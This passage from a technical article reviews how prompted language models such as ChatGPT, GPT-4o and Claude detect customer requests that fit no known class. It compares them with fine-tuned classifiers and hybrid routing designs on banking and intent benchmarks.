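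OffensEval and Davidson's collection both include tweets that annotators judged inoffensive. Running T3 on these tweets would directly measure the effect of source. If T3 flagged them about as often as the offensive ones, most of its success on tweets would come from detecting that the text came from Twitter.

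## Asking a language model whether any class fits

A company that uses a large language model through a paid service usually can't read its hidden states, but it can put the question in plain words. The prompt lists the classes, with or without definitions and examples, and offers one more answer for messages that fit none of them. For the bank, a prompt with three of the 77 classes might look like this:

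> Sort the customer's message into one of the classes below. If no class fits, answer "none of these".
>
> - Pending card payment: a card payment has not gone through yet.
> - Declined card payment: the bank or the shop refused a card payment.
> - Card arrival: the customer is waiting for a card to come by post.
>
> Message: "Why does my mortgage payment show as pending?"

The correct answer is "none of these", because the first definition covers only payments made by card. If the developer deleted "made by card", the mortgage question would fit. The wording of the definitions therefore sets the boundary, and the developer can move it by editing them, without retraining the model. With a distance or confidence score, the boundary depends on the training messages and the threshold.

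The model returns an answer but no score, so the developer can't choose a threshold that accepts 95% of known messages. Each prompt accepts a fixed share $a$ of known messages and rejects a fixed share $r$ of unknown ones, so its AUROC (with ties counted as half) is $(a+r)/2$. For example, a prompt that accepts 95% of known messages and rejects 60% of unknown ones has an AUROC of 77.5%.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4o on bank requests

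Early results were poor. *Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT the names of the known classes and told it to answer "unknown" for anything else. The paper compared ChatGPT with UniNL, which fine-tunes a small network and scores requests by their nearest neighbours. *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) ran a similar test with GPT-4o. Both papers held out about half of Banking77's classes, though not necessarily the same ones.

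| Method | Unknown requests caught | F1, unknown | F1, known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| UniNL | 78.2% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT, class names only | 22.2% | 33.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o, class names only | 66.0% | 71.6% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per class | 54.9% | 68.9% | 90.6% |

ChatGPT assigned most unknown requests to a known class. For instance, when a customer asked whether a top-up had been cancelled, it chose the class for charges on top-ups by bank transfer. GPT-4o did far better, but its F1 on unknown requests was lower than that of UniNL or the two-centre detector in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*. On CLINC150, whose classes are easier to tell apart, GPT-4o with ten examples per class identified 87.1% of requests from held-out classes as unknown.

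Giving GPT-4o examples of known bank requests helped it classify such requests but made it worse at detecting unknown ones. Wang, He and colleagues found the same effect with ChatGPT on 40 known classes. Going from one example per class to five raised accuracy on known requests from 76.5% to 86.8%, but cut the share of unknown requests caught from 45.6% to 32.8%. They suspect that the examples act as noise. Another possible reason is that each extra example is one more known request that an unknown request might resemble.

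With all 150 CLINC150 classes in the prompt, about 8.5% of ChatGPT's answers were neither a listed class nor "unknown". For example, it labelled a question about prime numbers "math", which was a sensible description but not one of the options. Sali and Toraman avoided this by using tool calling, which makes the model pick from a fixed menu, and added a "fallback" option for unknown requests.

### Newer models

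In 2026, Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5 all 150 CLINC150 classes and the option of answering "out of scope". It identified 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for a RoBERTa classifier trained on 250 out-of-scope examples. RoBERTa was more accurate on requests that did fit a class, at 96.0% against 89.2%.

Haiku also raised more false alarms, however. The recall and F1 scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of known requests, compared with only about 0.2% for RoBERTa. Suppose the bank gets 10,000 messages, 500 of them out of scope, and these rates carry over. Haiku would catch 428 and raise about 330 false alarms, while RoBERTa would catch about 290 and raise about 20. Setting RoBERTa to flag more messages would close some of the gap in recall, but Rodrigues and Vas don't report how much.

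Haiku remained accurate when the wording was damaged. Rodrigues and Vas turned 120 requests into synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the result automatically. At the loudest noise setting, the transcripts had a word error rate of 28.9%, but Haiku still labelled 92.5% of them correctly. This is encouraging compared with Li, Wang and colleagues' SCOPE experiments, where distance scores rejected most paraphrases of known bank requests.

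Marín (2026) released a harder test in *ZeroPoint*, along with a small model of his own. The test has 900 everyday requests and support tickets with four to nine options each, and in half of the cases no option is correct. Claude Opus 5.5 made the right decision in 60.3% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 59.9%. Four other models from the same two companies ranged from 57.0% to 59.6%, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 the best of them. Answering "none of these" every time would score 50%.

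I would not read this as proof that current models are nearly useless at the task.

Incorrect labels may be part of the problem. Marín made some of the unanswerable cases by deleting a ticket's assigned queue from the list, but where queues overlap, another queue may still be a reasonable answer.

Marín also asked the models how confident they were, and their answers could in principle supply the missing score. When no option was correct, the three Claude models chose an option with a stated confidence of at least 90% in 0.9% to 1.8% of cases, while the three OpenAI models did so in 22.7% to 26.0%. A bank that set a threshold on stated confidence would have to check it separately for each model.

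### Many classes, broad classes and vague names

Unknown requests are harder to catch when the prompt lists more known classes. With 20 unknown classes and only class names in the prompt, ChatGPT's recall on unknown requests fell from 72.6% with five known classes to 31.9% with 40. UniNL's recall also fell, from 90.9% to 77.3%, so some of the difficulty comes from the task itself, because an unknown request is more likely to resemble a known class when there are more of them. GPT-4o was less sensitive, and its recall with class names alone fell from 87.4% to 78.7% when Sali and Toraman raised the number of known CLINC150 classes from 37 to 112. On an insurance company's requests, which came with very few examples per class, recall with a few-shot prompt fell from 87.9% with 17 classes to 63.7% with 51.

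The breadth of each class also matters. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) tested this with 20 narrow classes of shopping question, such as requests for laptops under a given price or with quick delivery. The researchers merged up to five narrow classes at random into a broader one, and varied how many of the resulting classes the model had to choose from. As the classes became broader or more numerous, the AUROC for out-of-scope questions fell more for the language models than for a small fine-tuned classifier. Breadth hardly affected the language models' accuracy on known questions. A plausible explanation is that a model shown a class covering price and delivery treats it as general shopping advice, and so accepts a question about warranties.

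Their main experiment used seven models from the Claude and Mistral families on six sets of real customer queries. The best, Mistral Large, caught 64.1% of out-of-scope queries on average, but the spread was enormous. Claude 3 Haiku caught 96.1% in one shopping dataset and 3.6% in another, where the examples in its prompt came from six product categories and the queries from more than ten. (The second dataset has only 56 out-of-scope queries, so 3.6% is two of them.)

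Class names also cause problems. Banking77's held-out requests include "I don't understand how to top up my account", which ChatGPT assigned to a known class about topping up. This counts as a mistake in the benchmark, but a person given only the class names might well do the same. Definitions should help if they state what a class excludes. Arora, Jain and Merugu generated their definitions from each class's own examples. Such definitions may describe the typical message well but leave the class's boundary vague.

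### Wording in place of a threshold

Small changes to the prompt can shift the balance between missed unknown requests and false alarms. In one of Sali and Toraman's designs, a small classifier proposes a class and GPT-4o confirms or rejects it after reading examples of that class. With a neutral prompt, the system caught 62.7% of unknown Banking77 requests. With a more sceptical prompt, which included an instruction to watch for subtle differences, it caught 84.0%, but F1 on known requests fell from 93.0% to 89.7%.

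*Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026) compared two prompts on four open models. The first asked directly whether a message was an outlier, and it caught more unknown requests. The second asked for a class and told the model to answer "unknown" if unsure, and a smaller share of the messages it flagged were false alarms.

Other changes have less predictable effects. Wang, He and colleagues tried variants of their prompt on Llama-2 70B, whose recall on unknown requests was 49.5% with the original. Rearranging the parts of the prompt lowered recall to 33.4%, and asking for an explanation before the answer lowered it to 42.0%. A developer therefore needs labelled examples of unknown requests to choose between wordings, much as they do to tune an ordinary detector.

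### Small classifier first, large model second

Prompts with many examples take a lot of compute to process. With 45 examples for each of Banking77's 38 or so known classes, every request includes about 1,700 example messages. Sali and Toraman's confirming design needs at most 45, because the small classifier has already narrowed the choice to one class. The design also makes weaker models more useful. On CLINC150, Llama 3.1 70B caught 55.5% of unknown requests when choosing from the whole list and 95.1% when only confirming or rejecting one class. But the large model still processes every message, and if the small classifier proposes the wrong known class, correctly rejecting that class causes an answerable message to be flagged as unknown.

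Arora, Jain and Merugu send a message to the large model only when the small classifier is uncertain about it. They run the classifier up to 20 times with random parts of the network switched off, and treat disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. With Claude 3 Haiku as the large model, this took about 55% of the time Haiku needed alone. Average F1 was two points below Haiku's on five datasets, and four points below once they included the dataset with unfamiliar product categories. Presumably the classifier's runs agreed on some of those unfamiliar queries, so they were never sent to Haiku.

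In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) send a message to Llama 3.1 8B when its features in the small classifier can't be reconstructed well from those of the known training data. The prompt describes the three most likely classes and adds an "out of scope" option. They fine-tuned Llama on known messages alone. Each message was paired once with its likely classes and once with three wrong ones, for which the correct answer was "out of scope".

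Fine-tuning raised average F1 from 62.8% to 76.1% on three public sets of chatbot messages. On the company's own data, the whole system's F1 fell as it sent more messages to the model without fine-tuning, from 83.1% at the lowest routing rate to 74.8% when it sent every message. With the fine-tuned model, F1 stayed at about 85% at every routing rate.

Any design of this sort can catch only the out-of-scope messages that reach the large model. At Zaera and colleagues' most economical setting, about 30% of the out-of-scope messages in one dataset never reached it, so a better large model would not catch them.

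Running both detectors on every request avoids that limit but takes more computation. Grote and colleagues took a majority vote among their language models and another among three small classifiers. The language models' vote was right on 42.0% of unknown requests and the classifiers' vote on 38.0%, but at least one of the two votes was right on 60.6%. Flagging a request whenever either vote was "unknown" would catch many more of them, but it would also combine the false alarms from both.

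### Edits that stay within the known classes

None of these studies tests prompted models on minimal edits that move a message from one known class to another. The noisy transcripts and the paraphrases keep the original class, and the held-out requests belong to none of the known classes.

The designs should behave differently on such edits. When "pending" becomes "declined", a model that reads the full list of classes can return "declined card payment", and nothing needs flagging. If a small classifier misses the changed word and confidently predicts "pending", a system that forwards only uncertain messages will miss the error. The confirming design could catch it, because the large model must decide whether a message about a declined payment belongs with examples about pending ones.

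It is unclear whether the model would reject a wrong label, because GPT-4 often accepted wrong labels for edited sentence pairs in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Bank messages are easier than sentence pairs, and newer models interpret text more accurately, so they may do better. A bank could check this for its own classes with a few hundred edited messages.
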